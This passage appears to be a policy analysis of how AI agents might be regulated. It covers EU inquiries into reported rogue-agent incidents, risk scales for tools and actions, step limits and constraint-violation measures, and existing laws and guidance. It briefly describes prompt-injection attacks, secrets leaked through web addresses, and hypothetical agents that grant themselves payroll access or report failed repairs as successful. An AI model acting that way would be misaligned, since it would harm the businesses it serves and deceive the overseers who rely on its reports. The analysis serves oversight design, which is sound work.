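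### The Commission's inquiries

Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported on 1 August that the Commission was discussing the incidents with both companies. Its new powers took effect the next day, allowing it to demand documents, evaluate models and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

By late September it had sent developers of advanced models its first formal requests for information, which covered security, independent testing and monitoring after release. The European Commission called a special meeting of the scientific panel for 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents. At the meeting, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

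*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 14 October 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests for more information about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month, though the decision might slip to January. Its sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the research exemption. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that a Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing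 the replies.

The procedure for such cases is new. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how developers must give the Commission access to a model and how the Commission can appoint independent experts to help evaluate it. If the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, the regulation also lets the company see the file and respond in writing to preliminary findings.

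## Classifying actions by their effects, singly and in sequence

The OpenAI models that entered Hugging Face would have done the same damage whatever purpose OpenAI had documented for them. Action-level classification starts from an action's effects. An assessor considers what a single use of a tool changes, whether anyone can undo it, how much is at stake, how sensitive the data are, whom it affects, and whether it gives the agent more power.

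Most published scales start by separating actions that only read data from actions that change something. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposal for scoring a company's agents, gives a tool that only reads internal data a weight of 0.5 and a tool that makes irreversible changes, such as wire transfers, a weight of 5. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) has five levels, from read-only tools without side effects to tools that could cause large-scale harm. Its third level covers both lasting changes and access to sensitive data, so opening a medical file ranks above a change that is easily undone, such as renaming the file.

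### Whether anyone can undo an action

These scales depend heavily on reversibility, which is harder to judge than it looks. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for truly restoring an earlier state. Somebody must have a complete record of it, whoever the agent acts for must already have the authority to restore it without another person's help, and nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. From these they derive five classes, which the following table illustrates with office tasks.

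| Class | Meaning | Office example |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect outside the agent | Looking up a free hour in a calendar |
| R1 | Restorable | Editing a private document after saving a copy |
| R2 | Compensable at a known, limited cost | Making a booking that the retailer can cancel for a fixed fee |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Changing who has access to a folder |
| R4 | Irreversible | E-mailing a contract to a supplier |

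The e-mail is in the strictest class because the supplier keeps its knowledge of the contract even if the retailer deletes every copy. A backup protects against data loss but not against disclosure.

Undoing an action can also cause harm. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited one paragraph in each of four small text files, and a later edit changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the later work in all four files. A procedure that compared the versions and merged them kept the later work, but it left the file unchanged when both edits were on the same line. These tests are too small to show how often recovery fails in practice, but they show why "we have a backup" is a weak argument for letting an agent act alone. If configuration D deletes the web shop's database at noon, restoring last night's copy loses the morning's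 orders.

An action's class also depends on its inputs. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) puts drafting an e-mail in a lower tier than sending one to an outsider, and making a private calendar entry in a lower tier than rescheduling a meeting and notifying everyone invited. A deletion tool can remove three old files or all of them. A regulator that classifies tools rather than actions must therefore decide whether to judge a tool by the worst it can do or by what it normally does. Waghmare and Sufi start with the tool's broadest effect and allow a lower class only for inputs that fit a narrow, explicit rule.

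### Combining several criteria

An action can be irreversible but nearly harmless, such as permanently deleting temporary files. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing how agents handle risk, therefore treats several dimensions separately, including the intensity of the harm, the number of people or things an action affects (its scale), the sensitivity of the target, and how much other systems depend on it. Under this framework, leaking a password to a thousand people has the same intensity as leaking it to one, but a much larger scale.

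A regulator may still want a single number for risk, and *CASEL* (2026) calculates one by multiplying the probability that an action is wrong, *p*, by the consequence if it is, *c*, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a payment has a 1% chance of being wrong and a consequence of 0.9, while a draft letter has a 10% chance and a consequence of 0.05. The payment's risk is 0.009 and the letter's is 0.005, so the payment ranks higher even though the agent gets it wrong far less often. This calculation applies the AI Act's definition of risk to a single action, but it requires a new estimate of *p* for each action.

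Adding up the weights of an agent's tools is simpler but can give strange results. With the weights in *Recursive Governance*, forty tools for reading internal data would add 20 points to an agent's score, while three tools for making irreversible changes would add only 15. The paper gives this as a reason to reject a plain sum and instead uses a bounded formula that separates the number of tools from their severity.

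### Twelve classes of action

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) offers a more detailed scale. This working draft proposes a standard description of what a bank's agent may do and how reliably it stays within those limits. The group that wrote it includes a former acting head of the US regulator of national banks and several people who work with MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks. They think the approach could also work outside finance. The description includes a list of permitted and prohibited actions, drawn from twelve classes.

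| Class | Examples | Reversibility in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read or retrieve | Query transactions, search policies | Not applicable |
| A2 Analyse or compute | Score, simulate | Not applicable |
| A3 Draft for a person | E-mails, memos, code | Fully reversible |
| A4 Recommend or route | Set priorities, recommend an outcome | Fully reversible |
| A5 Write internally | Case notes, tickets | Reversible |
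| A6 Commit internally | Merge code, close a case | Semi-reversible |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer, publish | Hard to reverse |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Block a card, trade within a cancellation window | Partially reversible |
| A9 Move funds | Execute a payment | Irreversible |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions, deploy software | Irreversible and risk-amplifying |
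| A12 Delegate or create agents | Give another agent credentials | Amplifying |

The order does not strictly follow reversibility. Blocking a card ranks higher than notifying a customer, though it is easier to undo. "Irreversible" is also an odd label for a change of permissions, since an administrator can often withdraw one in seconds. A better reason to rank such changes near the top is that an agent can do harm before anyone withdraws the permission, as when D gives itself access to the payroll.

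The two scales can also rank actions in configuration B differently. Hsu and colleagues put payments above e-mails. Waghmare and Sufi put any message intended for outsiders in their strictest class, but a duplicate €180 payment to the cleaning company might belong in a lower one, because the company will probably return the money. Hsu and colleagues' order makes more sense if the e-mail is a note about a late delivery, while the opposite order makes more sense if it has customers' bank details attached. Waghmare and Sufi accept that reversibility cannot replace an assessment of severity.

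Besides the action class, Hsu and colleagues record the agent's autonomy, setting and safeguards, along with six modifiers. These include the sensitivity of the data it can access, the range of people it affects, and whether its tools are fixed in advance or assembled while it runs. The data modifier matters most for read-only agents. Judging by action class alone, they consider a fully autonomous read-only agent less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval, but they add that access to sensitive data can materially raise the read-only agent's risk.

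### The office agent on the action scale

One way to compare the four configurations is by the highest class of action that each can take.

| Configuration | Highest class | What data and people add |
|---|---|---|
| A: calendars and documents | A3, drafting | Depends on which documents it can read |
| B: also e-mail and payments | A9, moving funds | Suppliers' account details and correspondence |
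| C: also ranking applicants | A4, recommending | Applicant files, and possibly hundreds of applicants |
| D: also administrator rights | A11, or A12 if it gives another agent access | Possibly payroll and applicant files |

B and D now rank high, while C, the only high-risk configuration under the purpose test, comes just above A. Hsu and colleagues call recommendations, such as C's ranking of applicants, fully reversible. The recruiter can throw the list away, but once the retailer has hired someone else, the effect on an applicant wrongly placed near the bottom is not fully reversible.

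C's risk level rises if the classification takes into account the data it accesses. On the five-level scale in *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, access to sensitive data would probably put C on level 3, below the irreversible actions and system-level permissions on level 4. However, an agent that reads the same files to arrange interviews would move up just as far, because the data modifier reflects the handling of private information, which is a different danger from an unfair ranking.

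Counting the people affected comes closer, but the result depends on who is counted. *AURA-Eval* counts only what the action itself touches. C's action produces a list for one recruiter, so the four hundred applicants might not count. To include them, the assessor has to know that the recruiter will use the list to decide whom to interview, which is information about C's purpose. Stein uses a similar kind of information to judge how much is at stake when an agent uses a tool. Stein matches each tool to an occupation and uses the 0 to 100 rating that the US occupational database O\*NET gives for the impact of decisions in that occupation. This could give a tool for screening applicants a higher rating than a tool for sorting holiday photos, even though both only read files. The method helps less with an e-mail tool, which people use in nearly every occupation.

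So the action scale catches an agent that can empty a bank account or erase a server, but misses one that can unfairly deprive someone of a job. Annex III does the reverse. Better descriptions of tools would not close this gap, because the harm from C occurs through the recruiter. Hsu and colleagues leave fairness outside the scope of their profiles, so a bank could describe a recruitment agent accurately and completely in their format without examining its most serious risk.

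### Harmless steps that together leak a secret

Classifying actions one at a time has a further weakness that affects even B. Suppose a document lists the prices the retailer pays each of its suppliers, and an employee asks B to negotiate with one supplier. B reads the document, summarises it and sends the supplier an e-mail that mentions what its competitors charge. B has permission to read documents, write summaries and write to suppliers. The e-mail is in class A7, like an e-mail about a late delivery, but it reveals a business secret.

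Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, explain that ordinary permissions miss this because they usually depend on who the agent is and what kind of action it proposes, not on what it did before. They propose calculating, before each action, the probability that the action breaks a rule, given the agent's path so far. One of their rules applies to anything the agent sends outside the organisation. The score is the sensitivity of the most sensitive data the agent has read, divided by the maximum on the scale. If the price list has a sensitivity of 4 out of 5, any external e-mail sent after the agent has read it scores 0.8. If B has read only the shop's opening hours, with a sensitivity of 1, the score is 0.2.

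This rule can catch the leak even if the summary contains none of the words a content filter would look for. It would also raise the score of a harmless e-mail about a late delivery if B had opened the price list earlier in the same task. The score measures the sensitivity of what B has read, not the probability of a violation.

When several rules apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine their scores as

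*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…,

where each π is the score from one rule. Scores of 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.9. This is the probability of breaking at least one rule only if the rules are independent, which two rules about the same e-mail probably are not. There is also a problem in how they measure a whole task, for which they take the score at its last step. If B sends the prices and then files a note, the leak rule gives the last step a score of zero. A running maximum would avoid this. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and all three have ties to the company Kyvvu.

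Waghmare and Sufi tested a cruder rule. Once an agent has read data in a session, any action that could send data out moves to R4 unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied this rule to recordings of agents from two public benchmarks, including attacks that hid instructions in what the agents read. In 29 successful attacks, they could link the attacker's goal to a particular action. Their rule would have paused all 29 actions for approval, while a rule that separated only reading from writing would have paused 18. The other 11 were visits to web pages, which they classified as possible leaks. This is reasonable because an agent can put a secret into the web address it requests.

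In 1,209 harmless runs, the rule would have increased the number of approval requests only slightly, from 1,895 to 1,904. But 1,895 is already more than one request per run on average, and the recordings cannot show whether a person would have noticed the attack and refused.

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) say a risk score should also reflect whether untrusted content has influenced the proposed action. A request to pay €9,000 would then score higher if B had just read an e-mail from a stranger. They also warn against letting a score override fixed prohibitions, such as a ban on sending personal data outside the company without explicit approval.

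### Conclusions drawn from permitted data

An agent can leak sensitive information without sending an e-mail. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) introduces a benchmark in which an agent has six tools and an ordinary request from a user, with no attacker involved. No single tool result reveals the sensitive fact, but several together do, and the task does not require the agent to infer it. In the office, configuration A might use only permitted reads and see a weekly absence in an employee's calendar and a clinic's address in a travel claim. It could then mention in a staffing summary that the employee is probably receiving medical treatment.

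Surapani and colleagues compare this with an old problem in database security. Someone allowed to see only averages can ask for the average salary of a department of ten, then for the average without one person, and calculate that person's salary from the two answers. Database designers can limit such queries or add small random errors to the answers. Surapani and colleagues doubt that these methods transfer directly to agents, which combine text from many different sources. They would restrict what an agent may infer and pass on, as well as which tools it may call, but they consider the problem of limiting such combinations largely unsolved.

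The same difficulty arises when each agent has only some of the necessary capabilities. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents, each unable to reach a forbidden capability, may be able to reach it together. The proof needs only three capabilities. Suppose one agent can read the price list, another can e-mail suppliers, and the forbidden capability, sending suppliers the prices, requires both of these capabilities. Neither agent can send the prices alone, but together they can if they exchange messages. An authority that has checked each agent separately therefore has no guarantee that the combination is safe.

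Hsu and colleagues therefore record the joint action of linked agents and test them as one system. In their example, one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it. Their approach resembles the Commission's treatment of linked agents under paragraph 75, but the Commission looks for a combined purpose rather than a combined action.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

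An obvious response is to classify whole sequences in advance. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, points to the vast number of possible scenarios that arise when an agent can combine steps. A simple calculation gives an idea of the scale. If an agent has 20 tools and uses one at each of 10 steps, there are

20¹⁰ ≈ 10¹³

possible orders, or about ten trillion. An assessor who checked a million of them every second would need almost four months.

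The calculation assumes that any tool can follow any other and that the agent can use the same one repeatedly. It leaves out the inputs, so paying €180 and paying €9,000 count as the same step. Including inputs would make the number of sequences far larger. On the other hand, most of these sequences are pointless, and no agent would choose them.

The task is also less hopeless than the large number makes it look, because one rule can cover many sequences. Suppose one of the 20 tools reads confidential files and another sends e-mail. About 880 billion of the ten trillion sequences include a confidential read followed at some point by an e-mail, and a single rule about that combination covers them all. The hard part is identifying the dangerous combinations in advance.

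A separate calculation concerns repetition. Suppose each action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm. The chance that at least one of *n* actions does so is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ.

This is about 1% for 10 actions, 10% for 100, and 63% for 1,000. To keep the chance over 1,000 actions at 1%, the chance per action would have to fall to about 0.001%.

The 0.1% is an illustration, not a measured rate for any agent. The calculation also assumes that every action has the same chance of causing harm and that the outcomes are independent, but real mistakes tend to cluster. An agent that has misunderstood an invoice format may get a hundred payments wrong in one afternoon and none for the rest of the month. With the same 0.1% chance per action, the chance of at least one harm in 1,000 actions could be as low as 0.1%, if either all of the actions caused harm or none did, or as high as 100%, if exactly one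 action in every 1,000 caused harm.

The expected number of harmful actions is more robust, because it is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 whether or not the actions are independent. *CASEL* similarly adds up each action's estimated risk in a ledger, so that many small risks can eventually justify a check. But neither the ledger nor the 63% accounts for B's price leak unless someone has already recognised the e-mail as risky. If an assessor rates the reading, the summary and the e-mail at zero, their total in the ledger is also zero.

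### Osogami's limit on autonomous steps

If nobody can foresee every dangerous sequence of actions, a regulator could limit how long the sequences may be. Osogami (2025), a researcher at IBM, proposes this for advanced agents in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, out of concern about human extinction and irreversible global catastrophes. Thresholds for training compute, such as the one in the AI Act, can miss agents that gain much of their ability from computation while they work. Nobody can observe enough of the world to tell when it has become dangerous, but an agent's actions are much easier to observe and count.

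In its simplest form, the rule allows an agent to take *T* actions on its own if there is enough evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk. An agent that reaches the limit before finishing must stop or continue under careful human supervision. The count could include only actions with tangible effects, such as calls to outside services, and not the model's reasoning steps. A developer or deployer would tell the regulator which actions the agent may take, what the limit is, which actions count toward it, and what evidence there is that shorter sequences are safe.

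The formal argument rests on similarity. Let *g*(*z*) measure how dangerous a sequence *z* is, with *z* acceptable if *g*(*z*) ≤ 0. Nobody knows *g*, but Osogami assumes that it cannot differ between two sequences by more than the distance *d* between them:

|*g*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′)| ≤ *d*(*z*, *z*′).

If experience shows that a sequence *z*₀ is safe with a margin ε (*g*(*z*₀) ≤ −ε), then any sequence within ε of *z*₀ has a danger of at most −ε + ε = 0 and is acceptable. For example, if distance is the difference in length and ε is 1, safe experience with sequences of 1,000 actions justifies allowing sequences of 1,001.

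The steps are valid, but length is a poor measure of the distance between sequences. Two sequences of equal length are at distance zero, so the assumption forces *g* to give them the same value, which would make ten calendar searches exactly as dangerous as ten deletions. Osogami mentions more detailed ways to compare sequences that could avoid this problem, but considers length more widely applicable in regulation.

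Another version of the argument, which does not use distances, assumes that no single action can cause a catastrophe from a safe state, and that every sequence of *N* − 1 actions leaves the world in such a state. It follows that the *N*th action cannot cause a catastrophe. This does not allow an agent to continue indefinitely, because longer sequences need their own safety record before they can be used to justify still longer ones.

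That record is hard to obtain. With 20 tools and 10 steps, there are about ten trillion possible sequences, so a developer can test only a small sample. A sample is also weak evidence about rare disasters. If 0.1% of sequences ended in catastrophe, 3,000 independent random trials would still have about a 5% chance of containing none. Osogami accepts that the assumptions need empirical support and that theory cannot guarantee them.

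For the office agent, a limit on the number of actions would often stop the wrong task. With a limit of 50, A could not search 200 contracts without interruption, but B could leak the prices in three steps and D could erase a database in one. Osogami answers that developers should first remove individually catastrophic actions, and that an agent whose possible actions are too open-ended to check is not ready for use. Taken strictly, this might rule out D, since an administrator can run almost any command. But losing one retailer's database is not a catastrophe in Osogami's sense, so the retailer would still need to classify single actions separately.

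The result also depends on what counts as one action. A script that changes 10,000 customer records could count as one action or as 10,000. Osogami would let developers define the unit and sees an advantage in making them spell out what their agents may do. But this approach also rewards developers who choose large units. A regulator could reduce the problem by counting changed records or payments instead of tool calls, though that would require a different unit for each kind of tool.

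When several agents pass tasks to one another, Osogami would count all their actions on those tasks together. This is feasible if one controller coordinates the agents, but Osogami has no solution for agents that end up working together by chance. Osogami also leaves open how to make sure that an agent stops at its limit. One suggestion is to build the limit into the agent's objective. A counter in the surrounding software seems safer, for the same reason that a spending limit is better placed in a payment service than in the model's instructions.

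Despite these weaknesses, a step limit has some use as a backstop. If each action independently has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, the chance of harm before a person looks is about 10% with a check after every 100 actions, compared with 63% after 1,000. The checks reduce the total harm only if the person finds mistakes or stops the agent from repeating them. Approval also resets the count without undoing earlier actions, so the e-mails remain sent and the new permissions remain in place. Kaptein and colleagues include a more gradual rule, in which the risk score rises with each step up to a maximum.

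### Faroldi's measure of broken constraints

A regulator could also measure how often an agent's behaviour goes wrong over a whole task. In CERNAI's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Risk Management Framework*, the research centre that Faroldi directs argues that harm from an agent rarely comes from a single output and usually emerges over many steps. For agents in sufficiently narrow settings, Faroldi proposes to define risk by the constraints an agent might violate. Examples are avoiding certain states, using only permitted actions and not deceiving people. The measure adds up the possible violations, each weighted by its probability:

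risk = P(constraint 1 broken) + P(constraint 2 broken) + …

Suppose the software company has D carry out 1,000 repairs on a copy of the retailer's network. D must not delete data unrelated to the repair, give itself new access, or report a failed repair as successful. If D breaks these constraints in 2, 15 and 8 of the repairs respectively, the estimated risk is 0.002 + 0.015 + 0.008 = 0.025. This sum gives a false report the same weight as a lost database, so an authority would probably want to weight the constraints by severity or set a separate limit for each.

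The idea has older roots. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) defines risk as the probability that an agent following a given policy, or rule for choosing actions, ends in an error state:

ρ^π(*x*) = P(some later state is an error state | the agent starts in *x*).

Two agents with the same tools can therefore have different risks, because they choose different actions. The class of a tool cannot show this.

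Measuring whole tasks also deals with several of the difficulties above. "No supplier may learn another supplier's prices" is a constraint on the result, so it covers reading, summarising and e-mailing as well as any other route to the same leak. The tester needs to examine only a good sample of the orders the agent actually follows, not all ten trillion, and does not have to assume that errors within a task are independent. A constraint could even cover C, for example by requiring it to rank equally qualified men and women alike on average. But someone has to choose that constraint, and they are unlikely to think of it unless they know that C is meant for recruitment.

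Faroldi also describes an alternative measure, the expected gap between what an agent does and what an ideally aligned agent would do in its place. This measure requires more knowledge, because the evaluator has to specify the ideal behaviour. It is easier to say that D must not delete the payroll than to say how an ideal administrator would carry out every repair. In an abstract in *Agentic AI* (Zhang, Pengelly and colleagues, 2025), Faroldi makes a related measure precise for Markovian agents, whose next state depends only on their current state and action.

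Faroldi considers both measures compatible with the AI Act's structure and wants European standards bodies to develop ways of measuring constraint violations, as part of a separate method for assessing agents. But both measures need a fairly closed environment. The 0.025 applies to D on that copy of the network, with those repairs. The real network may contain software that the copy lacks, and an outsider may hide instructions in a log file that D reads. The company can write the constraint against deleting unrelated data without knowing where D will work, but it would need to know that to estimate how often D will break the constraint. Faroldi thinks nobody can make this estimate for a truly general agent, because nobody knows which tasks and environments to sample.

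Most office agents work in environments that are neither fully closed nor fully open. C's environment is fairly closed if it can read only applications for one kind of job, although applicants write those files and could hide instructions in them. B receives e-mail from anyone who knows its address, and D changes the network it works on. Constraint violations are therefore probably easiest to measure for C, which the action scale ranks too low, and harder to measure for B and D, where a wrong estimate could cause the retailer to lose money or data.

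## Laws and proposals that attach duties to tools and actions

Some EU law already attaches duties to what an organisation does rather than to the purpose of its software. A bank must check who is making a payment, and an employer is accountable for certain automated decisions, whether the software involved is an agent or an older program. Proposals for agents mostly extend this approach to tools and actions that no such law covers yet.

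### Acts that already trigger duties

Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists banned practices, contains rules of this kind. The bans cover both the sale and the use of a system, so they bind both providers and deployers. Suppose the retailer connects configuration A to software that infers employees' emotions from video calls. Unless the purpose is medical or safety-related, Article 5 bans that use, even though the software company sold A only for finding appointments and information in documents.

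The ban on harmful manipulation applies to a technique's effect as well as its objective, which matters for an agent that finds its own methods. Nannini and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office considers this ban and the one on exploiting people's vulnerabilities "particularly relevant" to agents, and that providers may have to design safeguards against both. But the list of bans is short, and none covers an agent paying the wrong account or deleting a database.

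Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, lets an organisation use software alone to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person only in limited cases, for example with the person's explicit consent. The organisation must normally offer human review. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, which for configuration C is the retailer. Article 22 probably applies if C e-mails a rejection to everyone below fiftieth place, but probably not if the recruiter reads C's ranking and makes up their own mind.

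Article 22 may still apply if a recruiter merely follows the list. In 2023 the Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to C's ranking. Article 22 is therefore one of the few action-triggered rules that can cover harm a system causes through a person who relies on its output.

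For payments, the duty falls on the payment provider, such as the retailer's bank. EU and UK rules require strong customer authentication when a user initiates an electronic payment, according to *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields. The payer must supply at least two independent proofs of identity, drawn from something they know (a PIN), something they have (a phone) and something they are (a fingerprint). The law firm Ashurst says the requirement also applies when an AI agent initiates a payment for someone.

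An agent has no fingerprint, and giving it an employee's PIN would defeat the purpose of the authentication check. Freshfields describes one workaround in which the employee authenticates first and the agent then receives a token, a digital proof of that authentication, valid only for a limited time and for limited purposes. Current rules do not explicitly provide for authentication by anything other than a person, so a bank may need to ask its regulator whether the token is enough. Osborne Clarke likewise finds no special EU rules for payments by agents.

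For remote payments, EU law also requires authentication to be specific to one amount and one payee. This is strictly action-level regulation, because authentication for a €180 payment to a cleaning company does not cover a €9,000 payment to somebody else. A single token for a month of bills fits this requirement poorly, although exemptions exist, including one for certain dedicated corporate payment systems. The rules are changing. Linklaters' *PSD3 breakthrough* reports that the European Parliament and Council agreed to replace the current payment services directive, PSD2, with a regulation and a new directive, but still had to adopt the texts formally.

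Financial regulation also attaches duties to actions. If an agent gives investment advice, the firm offering the advice has to comply with MiFID II, the EU's law on investment services. Telling a customer the price of a share is not advice, but recommending that this customer sell it may be, and one agent could do both in the same conversation. In the UK, senior managers of financial firms remain responsible for risks in their areas, even if the firm has not developed or licensed an agent itself.

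Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, doubt that laws of this kind can keep working unchanged. These laws assume that a firm can foresee and control the risks of its work. But a model's developer may keep a known weakness confidential, or a fault may appear only when several companies' components run together. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible but extend duties to its suppliers according to what each knows and controls. Their objection is strongest where compliance requires understanding the agent, as with investment advice, and weaker where it does not, as when a bank refuses a payment above a limit.

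### Nine kinds of agent and the laws they trigger

Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine kinds and match the typical actions of each to EU law, to show how many laws can apply to an agent. The table gives a shortened version. Apart from the AI Act and the GDPR, the main laws are the Cyber Resilience Act (security of digital products), NIS2 (security of essential services), the Digital Services Act (online platforms) and the ePrivacy Directive (confidential communications).

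| Kind of agent | Typical actions | Laws that may apply |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Looks up orders, issues refunds | GDPR; AI Act transparency duties; Digital Services Act on a platform |
| Recruitment | Screens CVs, ranks candidates | AI Act high-risk rules; GDPR Article 22 |
| Coding | Writes, tests and releases software | Cyber Resilience Act if the code goes into digital products |
| Finance and accounting | Checks invoices, triggers payments | GDPR; MiFID II for investment advice; AI Act high-risk rules for creditworthiness |
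| Sales and marketing | Writes to prospects, publishes posts | GDPR; ePrivacy Directive; Digital Services Act |
| Research | Searches and summarises documents | Copyright law; AI Act transparency duties |
| IT operations | Restarts services, installs patches | Cyber Resilience Act; NIS2 for essential services |
| Healthcare | Suggests diagnoses, summarises records | Medical device law; AI Act high-risk rules; GDPR rules on health data |
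| Personal assistant | Sorts and drafts e-mail, books travel | GDPR; AI Act transparency duties |

The office agent's four configurations roughly match four of these rows: personal assistant, finance, recruitment and IT operations. An administrator who switches the agent from A to B or D in a settings menu therefore changes which laws apply, even though its risk class under the AI Act stays the same.

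There are still few duties that address D's main danger. If the software company sells D as software that connects to a network, the Cyber Resilience Act will require the company to protect D against attackers, in full from 11 December 2027. But that act concerns security, so it cannot require that an agent outside the high-risk class not harm people in normal operation. Nannini and colleagues conclude that no other EU law imposes this requirement before release. General product safety law probably does not cover software sold on its own.

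The revised Product Liability Directive, which takes effect in December 2026, makes producers liable for certain damage from defective software, but only after the damage has happened. It compensates for injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not for purely financial loss. One of the paper's examples, in which a client loses money after an agent relies on outdated data and advises selling, wrongly implies that the directive covers such a loss.

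Because of this mapping, Nannini and colleagues want providers to begin with an inventory of the agent's external actions, data, connected systems and affected people. In practice, the provider would ask whether each tool processes personal data, connects to a device that generates data (such as a smart meter), publishes or moderates content on a platform, or operates in a regulated sector. B's payment tool processes personal data if any supplier is a sole trader, and the relevant sector rules are in payment law.

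The paper's claim that an agent's external effects always determine which laws apply is too strong. By its own account, the Cyber Resilience Act may cover an agent that customers install but not the same agent offered as a web service, and whether NIS2 applies depends on who the customer is. An inventory should therefore also record how the provider sells the agent and to whom. No list of D's actions can be complete, but the provider can at least list the accounts and servers D can access. The column for affected people may be the most useful, because it would list four hundred applicants beside a tool that only reads files.

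The obvious objection is the workload, since a provider that adds a tool every fortnight would have to repeat the exercise 26 times a year. One mistake can already lead to several reports. If a healthcare agent exposes patient data, the NIS2 rules require a first warning within 24 hours and the GDPR requires a notification within 72, each to a different authority. The Commission has proposed a single entry point for such reports. The inventory itself is easier to defend, because these laws apply whether or not the provider has made a list, and a provider without one may first learn about a duty from a regulator.

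### Official guidance on tools and reversibility

Singapore has gone further than the EU in describing risk through tools. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's media and communications regulator, IMDA, says that an agent's tools and its permissions on them determine what it can do. An organisation should estimate how bad a failure could be by considering whether the agent can change data or only read them, whether it can reach sensitive data and outside systems, and whether its actions are easy to reverse. The framework treats rescheduling a meeting as easy to reverse, unlike sending an e-mail to an outsider. The organisation should estimate how likely a failure is from the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and the agent's exposure to untrusted content.

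The framework is not binding. The ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as guidance that recommends measures, and the law firm CMS calls it a best-practice guide in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*.

IMDA also considers the field in which an agent works and how much error is tolerable there, and it mentions unfair hiring decisions as a possible harm. An employer that followed the framework would therefore treat both C and D as risky, whereas neither Annex III nor a scale of actions would cover both on its own. But the framework contains no formula or threshold, so each organisation decides for itself whether the remaining risk is tolerable. That works for advice, but a company facing a fine would want to know in advance whether its risk counted as tolerable.

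Spain's data protection authority set out a more definite test in its February 2026 guidance on agents and the GDPR, which Nannini and colleagues summarise. An agent should have human oversight if it processes untrusted input, accesses sensitive data and also takes autonomous action that affects people. The idea comes from the programmer Simon Willison, who found that a similar combination lets hidden instructions steal data. The guidance is not law, but the authority that wrote it enforces the GDPR. The authority also holds that an organisation remains responsible for an agent it deploys, even when the agent acts autonomously.

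This test considers an agent's abilities together, so it addresses harm that no single action shows. B reads e-mails from strangers, has access to confidential documents and can send money, so it would need oversight. C reads personal data in files that applicants wrote, but it takes no action of its own until the retailer lets it send rejections. The test is crude, since any agent with a mailbox and a few internal documents already meets two of the conditions, but a small company could apply it in an afternoon.

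The US standards agency NIST began an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. It has asked for information about risks such as hidden instructions and about ways to manage agents' identities, but this creates no duties for companies.

### Registering and limiting tools

The least disruptive duty would be to keep a register of agents and restrict what each can access. IMDA recommends that every agent have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and that the organisation manage all identities and permissions centrally. Permissions should cover only what the task needs and should expire. As a rule of thumb, an employee should not be able to give an agent more rights than the employee has. If a junior technician who may only restart backups sets up agent D, D could only restart backups.

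Unlike the AI Act's database, which records systems with a listed purpose, such a register would include D. An inspector could use it to see which agents can reach the payroll. But it would go out of date as soon as somebody changed a setting, unless the software that grants permissions updated it automatically.

Such restrictions, like B's payment limit, have to work outside the model. Nannini and colleagues would therefore give an agent that summarises e-mail read-only access to the inbox, instead of telling it not to delete anything. They derive this requirement from the AI Act's rule that high-risk systems must resist misuse by outsiders, so it covers C but not B or D.

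Many companies already manage staff access this way, which keeps the cost down. But IMDA acknowledges that today's access systems handle agents badly. They mostly use fixed permissions for one individual, whereas an agent may act for several employees with different rights or create further agents to help it. Limits on tools also do not prevent an agent from causing harm through permitted use, as when B tells one supplier what another charges. A survey cited by Nannini and colleagues found that current defences do not stop such harm.

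### Human approval for certain actions

If a tool is too useful to remove, a rule could require a person to approve some of its uses. IMDA suggests approval for irreversible actions such as payments, permanent deletions and messages, for high-stakes decisions, and for unusual behaviour such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems in proportion to the risk, but Nannini and colleagues read this as requiring prior approval only if the risk would otherwise be unacceptable. A duty to have a person approve B's payments or D's deletions would therefore be new.

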